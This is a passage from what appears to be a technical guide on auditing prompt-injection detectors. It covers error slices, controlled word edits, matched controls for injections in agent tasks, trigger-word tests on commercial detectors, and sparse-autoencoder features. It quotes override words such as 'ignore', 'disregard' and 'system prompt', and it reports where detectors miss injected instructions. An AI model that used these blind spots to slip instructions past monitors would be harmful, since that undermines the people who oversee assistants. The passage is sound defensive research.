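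Single words also can't express length, layout or the relation between two parts of an input. In one part of RewardBench 2, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length or formatting, such as answers longer than 300 words. For emails, similar tests could check whether a message contains a quoted reply, how many addresses it mentions, or whether a request appears in its last few lines.

### Starting from the errors

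The other approach is to collect the detector's errors and look for groups that have something in common, which researchers call error slices. A sensible first step is to sort the errors by what the owner already knows about each input, such as its source. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports that fine-tuning Meta's Prompt Guard 2 raised its false-positive rate on Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%, while the rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%. Counting errors by source would reveal that slice immediately, but a slice is harder to find when nobody recorded the property its inputs share.

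*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for this problem. It uses a model such as CLIP to turn images and phrases into lists of numbers in a shared space, where an image lies close to phrases that describe it. It then groups images that are close together and have similar labels and predictions, so that each group tends to contain one kind of error. Finally, it describes each group with the phrases nearest to it.

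In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu and colleagues tried the method on a network that recognised cars with an AUC of 0.998 but still made 155 errors on 50,000 images. One group consisted mostly of cars that the network had missed, and its descriptions suggested photos taken from inside a car. The images in another group had nothing visible in common. Some of the 155 images counted as errors only because the dataset had failed to label the cars in them. An owner should check the labels of the misses before asking a language model to explain them.

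To measure how often Domino finds a real slice, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 tests in which a classifier had a known weakness. For instance, they trained a network to detect neckties, using photos in which people with ties usually wore glasses. The network was right about 99.1% of people without ties, but only 51.9% of people without ties who wore glasses. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Finding nothing with such a tool is therefore only weak evidence that there is no detection gap.

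Domino's grouping step also works on text, and a current language model can write better descriptions than Domino's phrase templates. But general-purpose text embeddings mostly capture topic, so they may separate missed attacks about invoices from missed attacks about travel even if the detector missed both because the instruction came late in a long thread.

### Comparing missed cases with caught ones

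Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, look for features that correctly classified cases have and errors lack. One of their classifiers detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They mapped its activations into a space shared with text and subtracted the average for missed cases from the average for detected ones. They then retrieved the 100 sentences from radiology reports closest to this difference, several of which mentioned chest tubes. GPT-4o read these sentences without seeing any X-rays, proposed features that the classifier might rely on, and wrote sentences for recognising each one.

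To test a feature, a program separates the X-rays that seem to have it from those that don't. The group without the feature counts as a slice if its error rate is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class. The classifier was right about roughly 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with chest tubes and 31% in patients without them. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the classifier worked best on patients who had already been diagnosed.

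This comparison would be simpler for a text detector, because the inputs are already text. A language model could read 50 attacks that the detector caught and 50 of the same kind that it missed, and suggest what the caught ones have in common. This applies the earlier method of describing differences between datasets to two groups within one category. Because both groups are the same kind of attack, the model can't just report that the detector misses indirect injections, which the owner already knows.

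Ghosh and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the metadata of mammograms instead of sentences from reports. The features it suggested led them to a 19.5-point gap in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and a gap of about 10 points between two ways of encoding the image. Using metadata may be even more useful for email, where the sending program, language, text encoding and thread length can affect what the detector receives. A model that reads only the visible message would miss some of these.

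### Descriptions for text classifiers

*BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that researchers have tested most of these methods on images and a few narrow language tasks such as sentiment analysis. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) is an exception closer to the email detector, as it applies its method to classifiers of news articles, questions and tweets about COVID.

DISCERN groups validation texts by their embeddings and keeps the groups with an above-average error rate. GPT-3.5 describes what the texts in a group have in common. A second model, Mixtral, then checks the description against texts inside and outside the group, and GPT-3.5 revises it using the results. These two steps repeat for up to five rounds, until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and less than 20% of those outside. For one group of news articles, the final description was of debates about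 legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors.

The thresholds are looser than they sound. If the owner has 1,000 attacks and 40 are in the group, a description that barely passes could fit 32 attacks inside the group and 192 outside it, so only 14% of the attacks it fits would come from the group. The thresholds also measure how well a description matches the group, not how well it predicts the detector's errors. A description can fit the group perfectly even if the detector caught half of the attacks in it and missed the other half for an unrelated reason.

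Menon and Srivastava tested the descriptions by asking 24 people to decide whether new texts belonged to a group on which the classifier made many errors. People who read the descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw example texts instead. This is good evidence that descriptions help people recognise a group, but the participants didn't have to predict whether the classifier would be wrong.

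Revising the descriptions may matter less with a stronger model. The researchers also judged descriptions by how much a classifier improved after retraining on texts generated from them. On news articles with GPT-3.5, accuracy was 83.4% with revised descriptions and 81.0% with first drafts. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, at 86.9% and 86.4%, and on the question dataset GPT-4's first drafts did better than its revisions.

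### Checking whether errors follow the description

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter test for systems that locate objects in images. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each region of an image fits a description, and the description passes only if errors become more common as this probability rises. "Bicycle obscured by a person" passed, but "bicycle at night" failed because closer matches had fewer errors. The test avoids choosing a single cutoff for what counts as a match, though it improved F1 by a modest 3.7% on average over a simple error-rate threshold.

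The method also uses one language model to list ways a system might fail at a task, based only on a short description of the task, and other models to derive more ideas from captions of the actual images. On a benchmark of slices defined by experts, an average of 73% of the method's ten best matches for each slice belonged to it, compared with 31% for the next-best method.

That lead probably overstates the difference an owner would see. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and had to adapt the competing methods from other tasks. They also replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers wherever no expert slice applied, which removed the miscellaneous errors that make real slices hard to find. Published rankings of these methods also conflict. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER beats Domino in all their experiments, but in the *SliceLens* comparison Domino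 scores higher than LADDER on two of the three image collections, 1.00 to 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.85.

The *SliceLens* test is easy to apply to email. A language model can score how well each test attack fits a description such as "the instruction is in an old message of a long thread", and a program can check whether the miss rate rises with the score. Language models often propose the same idea under several names, so the owner should merge descriptions that fit the same texts. For example, *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in language models that judge answers, reports an "accuracy bias", an "educational value bias" and an "elaboration bias" for one judge. All three are largely a preference for more detailed answers.

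### What these methods overlook

A line of code can't test for every signal. Ravuru and Srivastava note that UNMASK can't find shortcuts based on meaning, topic or style. In one part of RewardBench 2, none of UNMASK's 95 candidates passed the screening, and Ravuru and Srivastava couldn't tell whether the data had no surface signal or only signals that their tests couldn't express. A detector of attacks may well respond to something like the tone of a contest entry, which a language model can judge only roughly.

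Having people mark examples can help, but it works best for slices that share obvious words, where it is least needed. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to recognise slices of toxicity data from examples that people had marked. With their simplest classifier, a few hundred marked examples were enough for slices of this kind, such as comments about women or Christians. For comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with, accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 marked examples.

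Errors that aren't in the sample can't form a group. If one attack in 200 is of a certain kind, a sample of 300 attacks has a 22% chance of containing none of that kind and contains 1.5 on average, too few to suggest a pattern. A model that lists possible failures from the task description alone can name kinds of attack that the sample lacks, but someone then has to write test cases for them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good way to tell whether such a list is complete.

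A shortcut such as the subject-and-body layout may also cause no errors in the available data, in which case grouping the errors won't reveal it. A language model that reads the training data could easily find the layout, but it couldn't find a pattern for a kind of attack missing from that data. Errors on other test sets can reveal that gap, so an owner needs both approaches.

The easiest mistake is to accept an explanation just because it fits the examples shown. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 1,000 attacks, and 48 of the 60 have an instruction inside a quoted reply. If 705 of the 940 attacks it caught also do, the miss rate is 6.4% with this property and 4.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

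People make this mistake with the output of slice-finding tools too. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that even when users could describe most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images that fit the description. Different users also drew different conclusions from the same slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also warns that an explanation written by a separate model may have no connection to how the classifier decides. That criticism applies to any investigator that reads only texts and errors. An owner can reduce the risk that a description doesn't predict misses by settling its wording first, then collecting new texts that fit it and new texts that don't, and comparing the detector's miss rates on the two sets.

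## Testing a proposed signal with controlled edits

Testing whether the detector relies on a proposed signal requires changing that signal in real inputs, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and comparing the detector's scores before and after the edit. A language model can write hundreds of these edits for a few dollars, so most of the work is now designing the comparison and checking the edits.

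### An edit and its control

Suppose the investigator proposes that the email detector relies on the word *ignore*. The owner collects harmless emails that contain it, such as "Please ignore my last message, we are still meeting at three." A language model rewrites each email without the word, perhaps as "My last message was wrong, we are still meeting at three." The new version is still harmless and means nearly the same thing. Replacing *ignore* with *disregard* would not be a fair test, because *disregard* is also common in attacks and the detector may treat the two words alike.

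If the score falls, the detector could be reacting to the loss of *ignore* or to the change in the sentence's length or style. The model therefore makes a control edit to the same original, changing about as much text but keeping *ignore*. Here are invented scores for four emails.

| Email | Original | Without *ignore* | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
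| 3 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Removing the word lowered the average score by 0.195, while the control edit lowered it by 0.045, so the word's estimated effect is the difference, 0.15. The third email's score fell further under the control edit, which kept the word, than under the removal. Without the control, this email would look like evidence that the classifier relies on the word.

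If aᵢ is the score of email i without the word and cᵢ is its score after the control edit, the effect is the mean of dᵢ = cᵢ − aᵢ. Comparing versions of the same email keeps the large differences between emails out of the result. A paired t-test then compares the mean with its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√n),

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of emails. Here t is about 1.6, which could easily be due to chance with only four emails.

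The owner can also reverse the test by adding the word to emails that lack it. Both versions can use harmless emails, so nobody has to write a working attack. It's best to record the scores as well as the flags, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is evidence that the classifier relies on the word, even though the email stays flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

### How UNMASK tests for reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava automated this kind of test in UNMASK. For each pattern that predicts a label, UNMASK starts with the check on unedited texts described earlier, which uses examples where the pattern is present but the label contradicts it. Suppose the classifier gives the pattern's usual label to a share r₁ of these n₁ examples, and to a share r₀ of n₀ comparison examples without the pattern. The test statistic is

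z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)),

where r is the share in both groups combined. In the earlier invented example, the detector flagged 15 of 50 harmless prompts with *ignore* and 49 of 2,450 without it, so z is 12.4. UNMASK requires a one-sided significance level of 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.3.

For patterns that pass, UNMASK selects training examples that have both the pattern and its usual label. GPT-4o receives each example with its correct label, the patterns to remove, and a list of other known patterns that it must not introduce. It has to make a small edit that removes those patterns and keeps the label correct. The prompt forbids swapping a listed word for a synonym that isn't on the list.

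Each edited text must pass two checks. The pattern's line of code must return false for it, and Qwen3-32B must give it the original label without being shown that label, so that the model can't just repeat it. If an edit fails, GPT-4o receives feedback along with its earlier attempts and can revise the edit up to three times.

For each accepted edit of a text xⱼ, UNMASK then computes

Δpⱼ = p(y | edited xⱼ) − p(y | xⱼ),

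where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the pattern's usual label. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. If the probability rises when the pattern is removed, UNMASK rejects the pattern, even if the rise is significant.

Writing and checking the edits for the sentence-pair task cost about $7. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same edits for BERT and RoBERTa, so differences in the edits can't explain why the two classifiers reacted differently.

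UNMASK has no control edit, which is its main weakness as a test of reliance. It compares each edited text only with the original, so a general effect of GPT-4o's writing on the classifier's predictions could be mistaken for reliance on the pattern. A large effect of this kind seems unlikely, since some edits barely changed RoBERTa's predictions and the film-review edits barely changed BERT's, but a control edit would measure it directly.

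### Nine signals for BERT and six for RoBERTa

UNMASK confirmed nine of its ten sentence-pair patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The verdicts were the same in all three training runs of each classifier. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the average change for BERT and the number of pairs, counting each original text once.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change in points | Reliance confirmed for |
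|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| *There*, *is*, *are* or *was* in the first, *no* or *none* in the second | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes, such as *all* in one and *never* in the other | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
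| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the first, *never*, *none* or *no* in the second | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The odds ratios are a poor guide to how much BERT relies on each pattern. Sharing more than two words has one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect on BERT. This pattern appears in 88.5% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, while the pattern with the highest odds ratio appears in only 1% of contradictions. Learning a rare pattern can add little to a classifier's accuracy, even if the pattern predicts a label very well.

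The evidence is weak for Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that neither classifier relies on the pattern with the highest odds ratio. BERT's predicted probability fell by 7.4 points, well over the 3-point minimum and nearly as much as for negation. The pattern failed only the significance test, with a p-value of 0.113 from 27 pairs. The paper reports a power of 0.34 for this test, so it would detect a real effect of that size about a third of the time. That figure seems to assume a cutoff of 0.05. At UNMASK's cutoff of 0.01, the power would be about 0.15.

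The pattern is also almost a special case of the opposite-absolutes pattern in the row above, and UNMASK confirmed that BERT relies on that one. It would be surprising if BERT relied on the broader pattern but ignored this version of it, so the result is better read as a failure to confirm reliance than as evidence that BERT doesn't use the pattern.

An owner can avoid this problem by estimating the number of pairs in advance. If d is the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, detecting it 80% of the time at a cutoff of 0.01 takes roughly

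n = ((2.58 + 0.84)/d)²

pairs. For the d of 0.316 observed here, that's about 117.

### Matched controls for an injection

The edits so far leave the true label unchanged, so a detector that does not use the signal should give both versions about the same score. Another kind of edit removes the attack itself, which changes the label from attack to harmless, so the score should fall.

Kale and Vishwanath built both kinds of comparison for probes that monitor an agent during AgentDojo tasks. For each moment when the agent had just read an injection, they made four other versions. The clean twin comes from a run of the same task without the injection. The harmless look-alike keeps the injection's formatted block but replaces the attacker's request with a harmless notice. The third contains a plain instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The last keeps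 the attacker's request but drops the formatting.

The table shows the median share that the probes on six language models flagged at a threshold of 0.5, in applications they had seen in training. Both kinds of probe trained on the same data. The regularised probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

| Version | True label | Standard probe | Regularised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
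| Clean twin | Harmless | 80% | 59% |
| Instruction to a human reader | Harmless | 90% | 81% |
| Harmless look-alike | Harmless | 98% | 95% |
| Attack without its formatting | Attack | 98% | 97% |

The standard probe flagged 80% of the clean twins, which contain no injection, so it must be reacting largely to what the twins share with the attacks, such as the point reached in the conversation. It also responds somewhat to the injection itself, because it ranked an attack above its clean twin 87% of the time.

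The instruction to a human reader is a rough control for the look-alike, since both add harmless text at the same place. For the regularised probe, the share flagged rose from 59% to 81% with the instruction and to 95% with the look-alike. The formatted block may therefore account for about 14 points of the look-alike's increase. This estimate is rough because the figures are medians over six models and the two texts differ in wording and length as well as formatting.

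Removing the formatting from real attacks made little difference, with at least 97% still flagged. But adding it to harmless text raises false alarms, so an owner who ran only the removal test could wrongly conclude that the formatting doesn't matter. It helps to test both adding and removing a signal, because a detector may flag text for any one of several signals.

Matched controls also show when a high score depends on how a benchmark was built. In the standard evaluation, Kale and Vishwanath's baseline, which used conversation positions and text lengths, did almost as well as the probes. But its AUC was only 0.65 to 0.75 against clean twins and 0.59 to 0.65 against look-alikes.

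### Moving a harmless question

Li and colleagues tested whether defences against prompt attacks react to position, trigger words and topic in harmless text. They studied two kinds of defence. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune the assistant's language model to resist injected instructions. Separate detectors, such as LakeraGuard and ProtectAI's version 2, classify the text before the assistant reads it. The position and topic tests cover only the fine-tuned models, so they aren't direct evidence about a detector that screens an email assistant's input.

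To test the effect of position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated multiple-choice questions into one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, ordinary Llama-3 refused 4% of the second questions. Llama-3 with StruQ refused 90% of the second questions but only 6% of the first.

The prompt changed more than the order of the questions, so what looks like a very strong effect of position may not be due to position alone. For Llama-3, the second question was placed in a separate "input" section. StruQ trains a model to treat text in its data section as material to read instead of instructions to follow, so leaving that question unanswered may be the intended behavior. Also, according to the appendix, the figures for the ordinary model come from prompts with a single question. If so, the 4% and 90% figures come from different prompts as well as different models.

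The results for Mistral, another open-weight model, are better evidence because both questions were in the same user message. The StruQ version refused 2.4% of first questions and 62.2% of second ones. For SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. The questions were paired at random, so a difference in difficulty can't explain gaps this large.

In these figures, "refusal" includes any response from which a program couldn't extract an answer, so a model that answered the first question and then stopped would count as refusing the second. The test shows that these fine-tuned models often fail to answer a later question, but it doesn't show that they judge the question to be an attack.

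A detector's owner can test the effect of position more directly by placing the same harmless instruction at the start, middle and end of the same email thread. As a control, the owner can move an equally long sentence that contains no instruction through the same positions. If the score changes with position only for the instruction, length and broken context are unlikely to be the reason.

### Taking out trigger words

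Li and colleagues measured how trigger words affect separate detectors. They compared false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts with false alarms on 113 NotInject prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Gap in points | Same prompts, words removed | Drop in points |
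|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 49.4 | 47.7% | 10.9 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 40.1 | 23.8% | 30.1 |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 21.7 | 86.7% | 0.9 |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 21.4 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 4.1 | 1.7% | 9.8 |

The drop is a much better estimate of reliance on the trigger words than the gap, because it compares the same prompts with and without those words. NotInject's prompts also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as topic and phrasing. For LakeraGuard, these differences account for most of the gap. The detector still flagged 47.7% of the NotInject prompts without the trigger words, compared with 9.1% of ordinary prompts.

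The gap can also understate the effect. Prompt Guard 2's flag rate on NotInject prompts dropped by 9.8 points when the trigger words were removed, but its gap was only 4.1 points because it flagged the edited prompts less often than ordinary ones. Of the five detectors, LakeraGuard has the largest gap, but ProtectAI's has by far the largest drop.

The increase of up to 50% reported earlier for this paper appears to be LakeraGuard's gap. The paper attributes it to inserting a single trigger word, but the figure compares different prompts, and the suspicious ones contain three such words. The paper also reports that harmless technical terms in control prompts had no comparable effect, but gives no figures. The removal test is therefore stronger evidence, although it has no control for the effect of deleting words in general.

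Deepset's drop of 0.9 points is one prompt out of 113. So small a drop doesn't show that the detector ignores trigger words, because it flags nearly every NotInject prompt with or without them. Removing the words might lower many scores without bringing them below the threshold.

The owner of a simple word-based detector can check its weights to see whether it relies on single words. *PIDS-Bench* trained a logistic regression on word frequencies, with rarer words counting for more. Words such as *disregard*, *guidelines* and *concealed* had weights between 4.06 and 5.88. Terms for overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7% of the 872 harmless lookalikes from public collections. The detector gave an attack probability of 0.717 to a harmless question about why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt.

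Each word adds its weight times its adjusted frequency to the log-odds of an attack. If *disregard* had a weight of 5 and an adjusted frequency of 0.3 in that question, it would add 1.5, and removing it would lower the probability from 0.717 to about 0.36, ignoring small changes in the other frequencies. The largest weights belong to common words such as *and*, *the* and *you*, which *PIDS-Bench* sets aside. An owner should check these too, because they may reflect differences in style or length between the datasets.

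### Why the topic test shows little

Testing for reliance on topic requires harmless requests that differ mainly in topic, with some topics in the defence's training data and others outside it. Li and colleagues describe such a design, but the comparison they report does not explicitly split requests by topic. They measured how accurately models answered questions from MMLU and two science and mathematics benchmarks before and after defence training. For Llama-3 with StruQ, for example, average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8%.

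There are no familiar topics to compare with, so this fall could be general damage from fine-tuning. Five of the six topic averages also match those from the position test to within rounding, so the topic results seem to include many questions that the models failed to answer because of where they appeared in the prompt. When an MMLU question came first, Llama-3 with StruQ answered 60% correctly, close to the ordinary model's 68%, although the topics were just as unfamiliar.

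For the email detector, a language model could rewrite the same harmless request for different departments while keeping its length and structure. Comparing the detector's scores for versions on familiar and unfamiliar topics would then show how much the topic affects the score.

### Harmful content or an injected instruction

A request to answer in emoji is ordinary when it comes from the assistant's user but an injection when it comes from a stranger's document. Biswas tested whether three detectors respond to this difference by separately varying each instruction's wording and whether it appeared alone or inside a document. Some instructions had harmful wording, as in a scam, and others had harmless wording that would change how the assistant answers. The table shows the average scores.

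| Detector | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |

Placing a harmless-sounding instruction inside a document turns an ordinary request into an injection, so a detector's score should rise sharply. The larger Prompt Guard 2's score rose only from 0.001 to 0.005, and the other two detectors' scores fell. Harmful wording had a much greater effect on the larger Prompt Guard 2, whether or not the instruction was inside a document. This detector seems to respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an injected instruction. In a mailbox, it might catch a scam but miss a stranger's instruction about how to word a summary.

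Only the larger Prompt Guard 2 fits well with Biswas's conclusion that all three detectors respond to content instead of structure. ProtectAI's detector gave harmless wording the higher score when the instructions stood alone, and its scores depended heavily on whether a document surrounded them. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 gave such low scores everywhere that there is little to explain.

A document also makes the input longer, which could lower the score by itself. To check this, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with ordinary document text or meaningless padding of the same length. With 600 characters of added text, ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 with document text and 0.600 with padding, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

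Biswas attributes the difference to the document's coherent text, but the padding may be odd enough to raise the score on its own. Scoring the documents and the padding without any instruction would help settle this. Biswas calls the experiment exploratory because the idea for it came after the main results.

An owner who repeats this experiment on company mail should include the unedited emails as a baseline. Counting the inputs above the threshold would also help, since a few high scores can account for most of an average as low as 0.005.

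### Deleting words or rewriting the text

Researchers were testing classifiers with edited texts long before language models could write the edits. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one prediction by making many copies of a text with random words deleted. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from the words that remain. If zⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses weights w that minimise

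Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z)²,

where the sum runs over the copies, f(z) is the classifier's score for a copy, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. A word with a large positive weight tends to raise the score when it's present.

Deleting words often leaves ungrammatical text, such as "movie bad" instead of "The movie was bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may react to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words. The removal test for trigger words may have the same weakness.

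*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to fill the gaps instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 versions of each text. For each version, it was given a different set of words to replace and told to leave the rest unchanged. It tried to keep the classifier's label in half of the versions and change it in the other half. The rest of the method is much like LIME's.

They tested the method on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the resulting word weights with the words people had marked as important. In the table, AUC is the chance that a marked word gets a higher weight than an unmarked one.

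| Method | Film reviews | Hateful and offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with deleted words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe, with free paraphrases | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM, with filled gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated gradients, using the classifier's internals | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |

Filling the gaps matched people's judgments most closely on all three tasks. It also did better than LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the whole text and so changes many things at once. This supports using small, targeted edits instead of free rewriting.

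The broken text that Mihaila and colleagues blame for LIME's poor results can't be the whole explanation. If broken text only added noise, LIME's AUC would be near 0.5, but on ungrammatical sentences it was 0.255. Reversing LIME's ranking would give an AUC of 0.745, higher than that of every method in the table. Something in how LIME assigns positive and negative weights probably lowered its score, so the advantage of fluent edits is hard to measure from this comparison.

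The test also measures how well an explanation agrees with people, which is different from how well it identifies what a classifier relies on. If a hate-speech classifier relied on a shortcut, an accurate explanation would give high weights to words nobody had marked. For a detector, testing a suspected signal with new edits and matched controls is more informative than comparing an explanation with human judgment.

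A language model can also refuse to make the edits. LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because of safety filters. An investigator that edits attack data may have the same problem, so the owner should count the missing edits. If the model refuses to edit the most blatant attacks, the remaining pairs won't represent them.

### What an edit cannot separate

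Even a small edit can fail to remove the signal it targets. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, GPT-4o had to remove a negation from a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal while keeping the contradiction between them. It replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepted the edit because its list of negations includes *can't* but not *cannot*. The new sentence is still negative, so this pair would understate BERT's reliance on negation if BERT responds to negation in general.

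The same edit removed four overlapping patterns. When several patterns occur in one text, UNMASK removes them together and attributes the full change in score to each pattern that disappeared. If the patterns all move the score in the same direction, the measured effect is best treated as an upper limit on what each one contributes.

In the CivilComments experiments, all ten patterns passed this joint test for both BERT and RoBERTa. When Ravuru and Srivastava required edits that removed one pattern and kept the others, the interjection pattern no longer passed for BERT (p = 0.068).

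Removing one signal at a time can also hide how much the classifier relies on it. Suppose the email detector gives a score of 0.90 to a message containing both *ignore* and *system prompt*, 0.85 if only one is missing, and 0.10 if both are. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.80. The owner can find such cases by testing pairs of signals in all four combinations, at least for signals that often occur together.

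A signal that the task needs can also pass the test. The largest effect in the CivilComments experiments came from removing derogatory words such as *idiot*, which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points for BERT and 65.6 for RoBERTa. Few people would call this a shortcut, because insults are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. Some of the drop may be correct, since a good classifier might give a much milder comment a lower score even if it still deserves the label "toxic".

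By contrast, removing religious terms lowered the probability by about 43 points. Most people would call that a shortcut, because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. We can tell the two cases apart by the definition of toxicity, but not by the size of the effect or its p-value.

The owner of the email detector has to make the same judgment. Suppose edits show that the detector relies on the subject-and-body layout, the word *ignore*, and sentences addressed to the assistant. By the owner's definition, the layout is a shortcut, because every email has it. *Ignore* is at best a weak clue. A stranger's sentence addressed to the assistant is close to what the detector should find, but the IT department may also send harmless notices about the assistant. If the detector also flags those notices, it has learned only part of the definition, and the owner needs to test whether the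 detector responds to what the sender asks the assistant to do.

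## Looking inside the detector

Controlled edits only test signals that someone has proposed. An owner with access to a detector's weights and activations can instead list what the detector gives weight to and then find out what each item represents. For a word-frequency model, sorting the weights is enough to produce the list. In a neural network, however, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first use a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activations into features.

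### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

Fomin did this for probes on Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 27, the model represents the end of the user's message as 4,096 numbers. A published sparse autoencoder turns these into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. If h is the list of activations, the encoder computes the features z as

z = σ(Wh + b),

where W and b are learned and σ sets most values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ = c + Σ zⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction that belongs to feature j. Training minimises

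‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty for having many or large active features.

That formula doesn't require a feature to match a concept that people would recognise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An owner who finds no feature for a signal therefore has only weak evidence that the language model doesn't represent it.

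A linear probe can use these features instead of the raw activations. As with the words in a word-frequency detector, feature j adds its weight times its value, wⱼzⱼ, to the log-odds of an attack. This "feature probe" is a different detector from the probe on raw activations, so a list of its largest weights doesn't directly describe the raw probe. If v is the raw probe's list of weights and the autoencoder was built for the same layer, the owner can write

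v·h = v·c + Σ zⱼ(v·dⱼ) + v·(h − ĥ).

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's contribution to the raw probe's score, and the last is the part of that score that the features can't account for.

### Labelling features with a language model

To label a feature, a program collects the texts on which it is most active, and a language model describes what they have in common. These labels can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected that phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64. The label accurately described the examples used to write it but didn't mention their language.

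A better check is to use the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new text. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that writes 12 texts on which a feature should be active if its label is right, and 12 similar texts on which it should be inactive. The agent runs all 24 through the model and revises the label when the predictions are wrong. One feature was first labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it responded mainly to informal French. For another feature, several different labels did about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature probably has more than one meaning.

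Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence for revision than it seems, because the agent revised each label up to four times. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. A fairer test would compare the original label with the agent's final label on texts that weren't used to choose the final one.

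The 12 negative texts matter most. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They rate a label based only on the strongest examples as weak evidence and ask for hard negatives and counterexamples. If a feature in the email detector is labelled "instructions to an AI assistant", emails without instructions would be too easy as negatives. The investigator should write emails that give the same instructions to a human colleague.

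### Which weights depend on a single dataset

Fomin used the feature probe to look for signals that work only because a particular dataset is in training. Let wⱼ be a feature's weight after training on all 18 datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 0.80. Leaving out one particular dataset reduces the weight to 0.024, while leaving out any one of most of the others barely changes it. The retention for that dataset is 0.024/0.80, or 3%, so nearly all of the feature's weight depends on it. A negative retention means the feature switches from indicating attacks to indicating harmless text, or the reverse.

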